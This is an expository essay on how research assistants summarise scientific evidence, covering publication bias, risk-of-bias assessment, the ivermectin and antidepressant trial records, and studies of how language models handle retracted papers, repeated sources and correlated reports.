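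People also cite papers without reading them. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) gives the example of the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a tool for appraising non-randomised studies. Many reviewers justify using it by citing a publication that calls it unreliable and recommends against it, so a high citation count for that publication would partly reflect how many people had misunderstood it.

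Publication in a prestigious journal doesn't guarantee that a result will replicate either. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. They found a significant effect in the same direction for 13 of them (62%), and the effects were on average about half as large as in the original papers. The project didn't test papers from lower-ranked journals, so it doesn't show that those journals are as reliable. But if about four in ten papers in top journals can fail to replicate, a reader can't learn much about one paper from a tag given to every journal in the top half of a ranking.

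Study-design labels are more defensible, since GRADE also starts by distinguishing randomised from non-randomised studies. But software often uses the label as a final grade, which would put the colonoscopy study near the bottom of most hierarchies even though it provides high-certainty evidence. The labels can also be wrong. Kolaski and colleagues report that even trained methodologists have trouble agreeing on how to classify studies, and that papers often describe their own designs incompletely or inaccurately. The problem is worst for non-randomised studies, where terms like "cohort" are ambiguous. They suggest recording a few basic features, such as whether the researchers randomised people, instead of choosing from a long list of design labels.

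Automated rigour scores such as SciScore, which Consensus uses for its journal tag, depend on what researchers wrote about their methods, the same weakness that made Cochrane reject quality scales. A team can mention blinding but do it badly. An experienced unit can also run a large trial and not report how it concealed the random assignments. Higgins and colleagues say that a reviewer could reasonably answer "probably yes" about concealment in that case, but a program searching for the relevant sentence would give the trial a lower score. Such scores may well encourage better reporting, which is useful in itself, but this does not show that studies with higher scores give more reliable answers. A journal's high score is even weaker evidence about any one of its papers.

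### Can language models judge risk of bias?

If language models could assess bias well, assistants would have less need for these proxies. Their performance depends a lot on the assessment tool. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* summarises earlier tests, in which models were more than 85% accurate with a version of Cochrane's older tool that relies on extracting explicit statements from the text. They did much worse on RoB 2, which requires more inference. One test found poor performance when the models received no worked examples, and another found accuracy as low as 57% in some domains.

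Errors in single domains matter because a bad rating in one domain determines the overall judgement. If a model were 75% accurate in each domain and its errors were independent, it would get all five domains right for only about 24% of trials. It could reach the correct overall judgement more often, but sometimes for the wrong reasons.

It is also unclear what the models should be compared with. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers independently assessed 46 trials from Cochrane reviews and then agreed on judgements, which differed significantly from those in the Cochrane reviews. A model that perfectly matched one group of experts would therefore have looked inaccurate against the other. Some of the models' apparent errors are probably cases where experts would also disagree.

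Even the newest papers describe fairly old models. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 between March and May 2025. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) covers work done between December 2024 and February 2025. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these tests probably understate what an assistant could do today.

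An assistant that reads only abstracts can't do a proper RoB 2 assessment, however capable its model is. An abstract rarely explains how researchers concealed the random assignments, and checking for selective reporting requires comparing the paper with a plan written before the researchers saw their data. Such an assistant would do better to answer "no information" for most domains than to guess.

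### When weighting failed: ivermectin for COVID-19

Weighted synthesis can also leave reviewers confident in a wrong answer. In 2021, Bryant, Lawrie and colleagues pooled 15 trials of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. They estimated a risk ratio for death of 0.38 (interval 0.19 to 0.73), a 62% lower risk with the drug. They assessed the trials' risk of bias and, using GRADE, rated the certainty of this result as moderate.

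One of the most favourable trials was reported in a preprint by Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt. Jack Lawrence, then a medical student in London, found copied text in it and serious problems in its data, including patients who had apparently died before the study began. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021. When Bryant and colleagues removed the trial from their analysis, the risk ratio rose to 0.51, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.95.

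The withdrawn trial had exaggerated the result, but the remaining trials still appeared to show that ivermectin halved deaths. A second team, led by Andrew Hill, had to revise its favourable meta-analysis. Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022) concluded that the significant effect on survival depended on including trials that were potentially fraudulent or at high risk of bias. Later, larger trials were also discouraging. In the TOGETHER trial (2022), 21 of 679 outpatients given ivermectin died, compared with 24 of 679 given a placebo. That is too few deaths to rule out a moderate benefit, but there was no sign that the drug halved mortality.

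A tally would not have avoided the mistake, since it would have counted the withdrawn trial as a "yes", but it would have limited the damage any one trial could do. Removing one paper from a count of 15 changes the "yes" share by only a few percentage points, while inverse-variance weighting sets no limit on a single study's influence. If the 550-person trial in the three-trial example were fabricated, 92% of the fixed-effect weight would rest on invented data.

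Lawrence and colleagues argued in 2021 that meta-analyses based only on published summaries are inherently unreliable, and that reviewers should ask for individual patient data. This would catch some fabrication, but many researchers can't or won't share such data, and an assistant that only reads papers can't request it. The assistant could check whether a paper has been withdrawn, and it could repeat the analysis leaving out each study in turn. For ivermectin, leaving out the Egyptian trial would have changed the estimate a lot without overturning it. The evidence stopped supporting the drug only when reviewers also excluded the other trials they had reason to distrust.

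## Whether any summary survives publication bias

Vote counts and meta-analyses both start from published studies. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. It can mislead both methods in the same way, because neither includes the missing studies.

A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. Let $p$ be the share of all completed studies that come out positive, meaning that they find a significant benefit. Suppose journals publish every positive study, and each of the others has a chance $q$ of reaching print. The published literature then contains a fraction $p$ of all studies as positives and a fraction $(1-p)q$ as everything else, so a reader sees

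$$\text{visible share of positive studies} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}.$$

The ratio of positive studies to others is $1/q$ times as high among published studies as among all studies. If one in five of the other studies is published, the published ratio is five times the true ratio.

In the thirty-trial literature described earlier, the treatment works but the trials are small, so $p$ is about 0.16. With $q = 0.2$, about 5 positive trials and 5 of the other 25 are published, and 48% of the published trials are positive.

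If a treatment does nothing, only about 2.5% of trials of the same size should find a significant benefit by chance. But researchers can p-hack by trying several outcomes, subgroups and ways of handling dropouts, then reporting whichever analysis shows a benefit. Fourteen independent attempts per trial would raise the false-positive rate to about 30% ($1 - 0.975^{14} \approx 0.30$). With the same $q$, 68% of the published trials would then report a significant benefit. A reader who followed the majority would accept this treatment, despite having rejected the effective one in the previous example.

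Counting directions or pooling the estimates doesn't help much here. The figures for the useless treatment assume that its positive trials average 0.7 standard deviations (significance requires at least 0.62) and that the others average zero.

| | Real effect of 0.3 | Useless treatment, p-hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Positive share of all trials | 16% | 30% |
| Positive share of published trials | 48% | 68% |
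| Published estimates above zero | 89% | 84% |
| Pooled estimate from published trials | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Of 30 trials of the useless treatment, about 13 would be published and 11 of those would favour it, which is statistically significant on a sign test (p ≈ 0.02). The two pooled estimates are nearly identical. Retrieving more papers would make each of these wrong answers more precise without correcting it.

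### The antidepressant trials

Normally nobody can see the missing studies, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds many of them. If a company plans to use a trial in an application to sell a drug, it must register the trial with the FDA and later submit the results on the outcomes it named in advance. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them.

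| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

By the FDA's judgement, 51% of the trials were positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 were, or 94%.

Missing trials explain only about half of this gap. If the 51 published articles had all matched the FDA's judgements, 37 (73%) would have been positive. The rise from 73% to 94% came from 11 articles that, in the team's opinion, presented a trial as a success when it had failed on its main outcome. Nine of those articles left out the main outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a positive result. An assistant would label all 11 "yes" even if it read them perfectly. The formula above does not account for this problem, because it assumes that published studies are reported accurately.

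Publication bias distorted the pooled estimate less than the count. The estimate was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the published figure was about a third too high. The inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. A reader of the published meta-analysis would have overestimated the drugs' effect but correctly concluded that they worked modestly better than a placebo.

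The biased count also gave the right answer on whether the drugs work, but this was luck and doesn't support vote counting. A reader who saw a tally of the full record, with 51% positive, would probably have thought the evidence was split, even though the pooled estimate from the same 74 trials had an interval of 0.27 to 0.35, well above zero. The trials' limited power had lowered the share of positive results, and selective publication had raised it again.

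Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals published all 15. Of the other 15, seven were published as negative, compared with three of 36 in the older group. Six were not published, and two appeared only in a combined article that presented them as positive. Counting the published trials would therefore have given 17 positive results out of 24, or 71%, when the true share was 50%.

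The pooled effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, half the inflation of the older group. When the team included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, both figures were 0.33. This second comparison is a weaker test, because the FDA approves doses that did well, and companies had little reason to hide those results. The sample is also small and covers one class of drug. Still, the findings suggest that the bias depends on when and where researchers did the work, so an assistant can't correct every literature by the same amount.

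### Statistical corrections and where they fail

Without a regulator's files, analysts try to infer the missing studies from the published ones. The oldest approach is the funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect size against its standard error. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the wide end will be sparse.

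A funnel plot fails to reveal publication bias when the missing studies are not the small ones. For the older antidepressant group, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no apparent asymmetry on visual inspection of the published trials for any of the 12 drugs, even though 23 trials were missing. This is probably because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

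The funnel plot can also be lopsided when no studies are missing. Small trials of psychotherapy, for example, may offer more intensive treatment than large ones and so have larger true effects. This matters for PET-PEESE, which fits a line or curve through the funnel to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) reports that a conventional meta-analysis puts the effect at 0.72, while PET-PEESE analyses of the literature average 0.18. The first would be a large benefit and the second a small one, and the funnel plot alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

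Trim-and-fill removes some of the large-effect studies that make the funnel plot lopsided and adds imaginary small-effect ones until the plot is symmetrical. According to the methods blog Data Colada, it generally fails to correct for publication bias and can adjust the estimate even when there is none. This is partly because the method assumes the most unfavourable estimates are missing, whereas journals mostly select for statistical significance.

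Selection models address significance directly by estimating how much less likely nonsignificant studies are to be published, then giving extra weight to those that are. In the invented example, a model that correctly found $q = 0.2$ would count each published nonsignificant trial five times. This lowers the pooled estimate for the treatment that works from 0.49 to the true 0.30. The estimate for the useless treatment is still far too high at 0.21, because p-hacking changed the trials' results as well as which ones were published. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) similarly describes selection models as an almost perfect fit for publication bias but p-hacking as much harder to model.

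P-curve uses only the significant results, so it doesn't matter how many nonsignificant ones are missing. If there is no effect and no p-hacking, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If there is a real effect, more of them are close to zero. The method needs a fair number of significant results to detect this, especially when power is low. In the thirty-trial literature, about 63% of the significant p-values would be below 0.025, compared with 50% for a useless treatment, and five trials are too few to show the difference. P-hacking can distort the curve, since researchers who stop as soon as they get below 0.05 produce a cluster of values just under it. When true effects vary, the significant studies tend to be those with larger effects, so p-curve's estimate is too high for the literature as a whole.

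Methods that correct for publication bias often disagree about the same data. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) gives an example from research on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. A funnel-based regression suggests an effect close to zero, while a selection model gives 0.33. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), a selection model likewise gives an estimate much closer to the uncorrected average than a funnel-based method does.

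Simulations haven't shown any correction method to be clearly best either. In *Complete Results*, which ranks methods by their error across many simulated literatures, the best method has an average rank of only 7.4, so others often beat it. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) gives a more favorable assessment of a Bayesian method called RoBMA, which averages selection models and PET-PEESE, weighting each by how well it fits the data. But it also repeats the advice to use selection models in a sensitivity analysis rather than rely on them alone for a single corrected estimate.

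One such sensitivity analysis is simple enough for an assistant to run routinely. It discards every significant favourable result and pools the rest to estimate the effect under the worst possible publication bias. In the invented example, this gives 0.21 for the treatment that works and zero for the one that doesn't, though the two looked the same in the ordinary pooled result. But with only about five such trials in print, the estimate would be too imprecise to rely on.

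### Meta-analyses compared with large replications

Multi-laboratory replications offer a more direct check, because many laboratories run the same preregistered study and the organisers publish the combined result whatever it is. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) covers 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a replication of this kind. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the effects. On average, the meta-analytic effects were almost three times as large, and three methods of correcting for bias made little difference.

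This seriously undermines the idea that pooling is enough to make a summary trustworthy. Kvarven and colleagues did not test vote counts, but a count of the same published studies would have missed the same unpublished results.

*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses the data and argues that meta-analyses are still informative. Effects with larger meta-analytic estimates tended to have larger replication estimates, with a correlation of 0.72, though the interval for a sample of 15 is wide (0.32 to 0.90). Meta-analyses seem better at ranking effects than at measuring them, since the best-fitting line predicts a replication estimate of about 0.14 for a pooled effect of 0.4, and roughly zero for a pooled effect of 0.2.

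They also doubt that publication bias explains the whole gap. They ran the worst-case analysis on 13 of the meta-analyses, removing all the significant favourable results. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but eight of the 13 estimates were still larger than the replication's. This argument is fairly strong but not conclusive, because the analysis assumes that journals select only for significance. If they also prefer near misses to clear failures, the estimates from published nonsignificant studies would be inflated as well.

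Lewis and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain some of the rest. One replication tested whether imagining a conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to have one. Like the original study, 34 of the 35 sites used Muslims as the other group. But the original participants were British students, while the replication covered nine countries where prejudice against Muslims probably varies. Small changes to materials can matter too. Two members of the team had earlier replicated a study of how people learn categories and got an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they removed several minor differences in method, a later attempt gave 0.71.

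A research assistant's user who tries the standard version of the treatment should expect a smaller effect than the pooled estimate, whether the published effects are inflated or depend on careful tailoring.

### What an assistant could check

An assistant can look for the missing studies, which no statistical correction can do. Trial registries list studies before their results exist, and some also hold results that no journal published. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals later made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and led to a results database.

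Even a list of trials without their results would improve a tally. If the 74 antidepressant trials had been on a public registry, an assistant could have reported that 48 of them (65%) had a positive publication and that it couldn't find any publication for 23. This would be less misleading than reporting that 94% of the published trials were positive. For approved drugs, the assistant could also read the FDA's reviews, many of which are online. But registries cover older trials poorly, and Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in fines for breaches of the reporting law uncollected.

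The next check is whether a published paper reports the outcome its researchers registered. People rarely check this. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The free tool it describes, also called RegCheck, fetches a registration from ClinicalTrials.gov or takes an uploaded one, splits it and the paper into short passages, and retrieves the passages relevant to each item, such as the primary outcome or sample size. A language model then judges whether the two documents match, differ or contain too little evidence to tell. The user can click through to the quoted text.

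In the team's invented example, a diabetes trial registers the average change in blood sugar as its main outcome, but the paper reports the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below a threshold. RegCheck marks this as a deviation. A check like this could have caught all 11 of the misreported antidepressant trials if their protocols had been public. Cummins and colleagues say the tool seems very accurate in their own use, but they have not yet published a formal evaluation. It also checks only papers that someone has already found, so it doesn't help with unpublished trials. Scienceverse describes a more modest tool, which retrieves a preregistration and shows the planned sample size but leaves the comparison to the reader.

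*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports accuracy on one part of the task, deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. This can require medical knowledge. "Glycaemic control" counts as a match for a particular blood-sugar measure, but "systolic BP" is narrower than "blood pressure" and doesn't count. The best combination of three small open models was right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, while always answering "different" would have been right on about 79%. When the models said that two outcomes matched, they were wrong about a quarter of the time. These models have at most 8 billion parameters and were already old when the paper came out, so a current assistant would probably do much better.

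Checking for retractions should be easier, since it only requires looking up each paper in a database. Language models do badly when they rely on memory instead. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, without internet access, on 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models said that 82% to 88% had not been retracted, often on the grounds that the title and abstract didn't mention it. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 retracted or questioned papers. None of the 6,510 evaluations mentioned the retractions or concerns.

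Assistants that search the literature have made the same mistake. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked several of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without warning that the papers had been retracted. Consensus then made a fairly simple fix by adding retraction data from several sources, and it cited only five of the papers in an August retest.

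Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, from a general overview of the topic to the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for eight papers, and Consensus did so for none. Consensus included a retracted paper without a warning in six of the 15 topic overviews, and ChatGPT 5 did so in three. The version of Consensus tested dates from July, so the test may have missed most of the benefit of the new data.

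Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, found that scite's assistant and the library tool Primo could retrieve a record marked as retracted and still summarise the paper without mentioning the retraction. Several systems also gave no warning about an uploaded PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. Tay recommends that developers use Retraction Watch's free database to filter out retracted papers by default, and add any warnings with ordinary code instead of relying on the language model. This would remove some bad studies from a summary, but the summary would still lack good studies that were never published.

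An assistant could also give more weight to preregistered studies. A preregistration label alone is weak evidence because, as Cummins and colleagues note, researchers often depart from their plans without saying so, and some plans are too vague to constrain them. Registered Reports are a better signal because a journal reviews the plan and provisionally agrees to publish before anyone collects data, so $q$ should be close to 1. More than 300 journals offered this format by late 2021, though few major medical journals did.

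Giving extra weight to studies such as Registered Reports in a single average would reduce the bias but not remove it, as with the quality scores described earlier. Showing these studies separately would be more useful. If the Registered Reports on a treatment average 0.30 and the other published trials average 0.49, a reader who sees both figures has a good reason to trust the smaller one.

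## Whether language models count papers when no tally is shown

An assistant could drop the coloured bar and give the user only a paragraph of prose. That would remove the misleading percentage, but a language model would still have to decide which answer the evidence supports. If it chooses the answer that appears in the most papers, the reader still gets a vote count but can no longer see how many papers support each answer.

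### Models with the same studies as the reviewers

The benchmark MedEvidence tests whether a model given the same studies as a careful review reaches the same conclusions. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, wrote 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the outcome with another, and the model must answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". It receives the studies that the reviewers used, in full text where openly available and as abstracts otherwise. The team kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis reported usable numbers, so the model usually had the data it needed.

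The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions (interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Models that reason at length before answering did not consistently do better than the others, and increasing model size beyond about 70 billion parameters helped little.

For each question, the team also calculated the share of individual studies that agreed with the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every study agreed and 41.21% of the time when none did. Accuracy also rose with the certainty the reviewers assigned to the evidence. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism and struggle to judge the quality of evidence.

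They then tried a more demanding prompt, which required each model to summarise each study's design and participants, grade its evidence on a standard scale, and answer from these summaries. Accuracy still rose with the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points. This is a slightly unfair test of grading, because the models also had to work from their own summaries instead of the papers, and the summaries may have left out numbers they needed.

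### Why low agreement does not prove counting

Vote counting would produce the pattern in MedEvidence, but so would other weaknesses. Questions on which no study agrees with the review are harder for anyone, because the right answer may appear only after pooling several small trials. A model could try to pool the trials, rather than count votes, and still get the pooling wrong.

In one example, the question was whether draining fluid after surgery affects lymphocysts, which are pockets of lymph fluid. Two trials had compared draining with not draining. DeepSeek V3 read one trial as conflicting and the other as finding no difference, so it answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference. All 24 models got this question wrong. DeepSeek V3 failed to combine the results, and it had no majority to follow.

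The agreement figures are also partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 produced them. The team showed it one study at a time and recorded agreement whenever its answer matched the review's. For a question with a single study, this check is almost the same as the main test. With randomness turned off, the model will probably give the same answer both times, so it will tend to be right at 100% agreement and wrong at 0%, even though there is nothing to count.

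One single-study question asked whether daily testing of pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19 leads to more infections than ten days of isolation. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because the only study had a wide confidence interval, and staff test results were missing for 24% of the isolation schools and 17% of the testing schools. DeepSeek V3 had the full text and answered "no difference". This mistake shows too little scepticism about one study, so it isn't an example of vote counting. No model reached 60% accuracy on single-study questions, and accuracy had no clear relationship with the number of studies, which suggests that much of the models' difficulty is unrelated to counting papers.

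Questions whose correct answer is "uncertain effect" probably add to the pattern. All the models did badly on these questions because they rarely chose that answer. A model reading only one paper will rarely choose it either, so these questions will tend to fall in the low-agreement group.

DeepSeek V3 was right on 41% of the questions where no study agreed with the review, which is better than vote counting should do. A model that only counts studies will be wrong whenever they all point to the same wrong answer. Some of the correct answers could be luck, since a model that counts might answer "no difference" when studies split between "higher" and "lower". The model may also have learned the Cochrane review's conclusion during training. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that models answered questions about systematic reviews more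 accurately when the review had more citations, which suggests that they were partly reproducing well-known results from training.

MedEvidence therefore shows that models from early 2025 often failed to match expert reviewers, but not that they failed by counting. The newest models it tested date from spring 2025, so the 62% figure is also a poor guide to current assistants. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) avoids the circular labels. Two specialists independently checked whether the abstracts behind each question were compatible, only seemed to conflict, conflicted or were insufficient. It kept only questions whose labels both specialists confirmed, and 3,602 remained after a further automatic check.

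### Repetition against credibility

Experiments that vary only the number of documents are a better way to detect counting. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, so that models could not rely on memory. They asked 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to choose between the facts in each pair.

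When each fact came from a different kind of source, the models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The team then set one table of facts from a government body against a conflicting claim from social media, which it presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference | Which side the models favoured |
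|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |

A fact should become more credible when a second user independently confirms it, not when one user repeats it. The models did nearly the opposite. Repeating the table shifted their preference by 30 points without adding a source, while naming a second user without repeating the table shifted it by only 6. Giving weight to repetition of the same source is cruder than vote counting, which counts each study once.

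Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Extra training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked better, cutting the effect by up to 79%. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have made them rely more on superficial features of the text. They were also given facts without any study methods to assess, so the experiment is better evidence of how models treat copied claims than of how they weigh trials.

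Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used more realistic material. The GroupQA dataset has 1,635 contested yes/no questions and 15,058 extracts from web pages, about nine per question. Naphade recorded a model's answer without any documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. Across four models, different documents reversed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and paraphrases in 70% to 77%.

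Variety did matter at first. When different documents changed a model's answer, it took 1.3 to 1.5 documents on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 for paraphrases. Paraphrases became more effective only as their number grew. The comparison is imperfect because software rated about three-quarters of the extracts weak, and one published example is just an entry from a reference list. Ten different extracts may therefore contain far fewer than ten good arguments.

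The effect of repetition also weakened when the model began with one document on each side. The largest of the four models, Llama-3.1-70B, then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases. This setup is closer to that of an assistant that retrieves papers on both sides. When given all the documents for a question, the four models sided with the majority 68% to 73% of the time, whereas a pure vote counter would always do so.

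Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't reliably reveal what drove it. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model picked the right one for only 26% of the questions, which is better than the roughly 11% expected from random guessing among nine documents. Naphade also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the answers, but this is weak evidence about reasoning models because the prompt asked for the reasoning after the answer.

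Following the majority can also hide correct answers. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built 500 ambiguous questions with one to three correct answers, each supported by one to three documents. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's birth year has one answer for the basketball player and another for the computer scientist, who may appear in only one document. The team also added up to two documents with false answers and up to two irrelevant ones. The standard methods they tested did worse as the number of documents supporting each correct answer became more unequal.

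The team's own method assigns each document to a separate model instance, and the instances then debate. This helps keep a lone document from being overlooked, and it reduced the losses. But a paper that appears twice in the search results would still get two instances in the debate.

### One source presented as four

The way an assistant formats its search results can change how much weight a source gets. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, showed models four 40-word passages from a single document, either as one 160-word record or as four 40-word records. The words and their order were identical, and other records supported the opposite answer. Splitting the document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, across four small open-weight models and two sets of questions. Putting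 passages from four different sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points.

Four records also need more headings and separators than one, which made the prompt 43 to 63 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word). A model might have responded to this extra formatting. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues built a second version in which every prompt had the same six slots, with the same headings and labels. The 160 words either filled one slot and left three empty, or were spread evenly over four. Invisible spaces at the end made the two prompts exactly the same length.

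In the controlled experiment, the effect of splitting fell to between 0.6 and 10 points, and the effect of merging to between 1 and 13. All 16 estimates were still in the predicted direction, and 12 had intervals entirely above zero. Averaged over the models and question sets, splitting a source raised its influence by about 22 points in the original experiment and about 5 in the controlled one. Most of the original effect therefore depended on features that the control removed.

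However, the control may remove too much. The empty slots kept their labels, so both versions showed four labelled records on the same side. If a model counts labelled records, even empty ones, the control hides that behaviour. The 5-point figure is good evidence that the placement of text matters in itself, but an assistant that turns one paper into four search results also adds labels, so the 22-point figure may be closer to what happens in practice.

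Another part of the study tested copies of whole records. Each prompt began with one record for an answer and two against it, and the team then replaced the single record with four copies of it. This made the copied side win 9 to 49 percentage points more often in the same four models. Using four different records instead of four copies added another 0.4 to 16 points. The gain was smallest in Phi-4-mini, where three new sources had almost no more effect than three extra copies. Telling the models to count copies only once reduced the effect of copying by at most 11 points and sometimes slightly increased it.

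But these models don't follow a consistent counting rule. In a test with fictional products, the team split four write-ups of one advertising brief into separate records. This helped the advertised product by 10 to 27 points in three models but hurt it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. The order of the records mattered even more. For Qwen3-8B, splitting four independent sources into separate records raised their influence by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

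Liu and colleagues recommend grouping related records before the model reads them. An assistant could combine all the papers from one trial into a single record and remove the duplicated text. But the software would have to group them correctly, since wrongly merging four independent trials would make the model give them too little weight. The models in this study have at most 14 billion parameters and are much weaker than those behind current commercial assistants, so the exact figures probably don't apply to those assistants.

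### When a repeat report carries new information

Counting each source once seems an obvious remedy, but it is right only when the extra reports add nothing. Suppose a source is correct 75% of the time, and each report of it gets the source's answer wrong 20% of the time. One report is then correct with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65.$$

Now suppose three such reports from the same source all say "yes", and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. The reports could agree because the source was right and they all copied it correctly, or for less likely reasons, such as the source being wrong. Taking all of these into account, the probability that "yes" is correct is

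$$\frac{0.75(0.8)^3 + 0.25(0.2)^3}{0.75(0.8)^3 + 0.25(0.2)^3 + 0.25(0.8)^3 + 0.75(0.2)^3} \approx 0.74.$$

The probability is higher than the 65% we get by counting the source once, because the second and third reports make a copying error less likely. But it can't exceed 75%, the reliability of the source itself, however many reports agree. Treating the three reports as independent gives 86%, which is too high because they could all repeat the same mistake from the source.

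Scientific papers can overlap in a similar way. Three papers on one group of pupils share any flaw in how the researchers recruited them, but a later paper may add a longer follow-up or correct a data error. For estimates with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result that $k$ reports whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ are worth

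$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. Six papers from one research group with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth about 1.7 independent papers. A tally counts them as six, and a rule of one vote per group counts them as one.

Shao and colleagues tested models on 2,976 artificial problems of this kind. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The prompt gave all the relevant probabilities, so each problem had an exact answer by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They also varied how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports should count as, and how many they did count as in the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models tested.

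| Correlation between reports from one source | Exact worth | Probability, starting from 50% | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, and treated three perfect copies almost like three independent reports. Two stronger models were far more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in all but two of the 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Language models therefore don't inevitably double count.

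The team then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus 5.5 and Sol followed this rule perfectly, and their answers got worse whenever the other reports contained information. With uncorrelated reports, their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, or a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. The rule also made Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the correlation was low, but it improved them when the correlation was high because it corrected a larger mistake there. Developers would need to measure how a model handles repeated evidence before deciding whether to give it such a rule.

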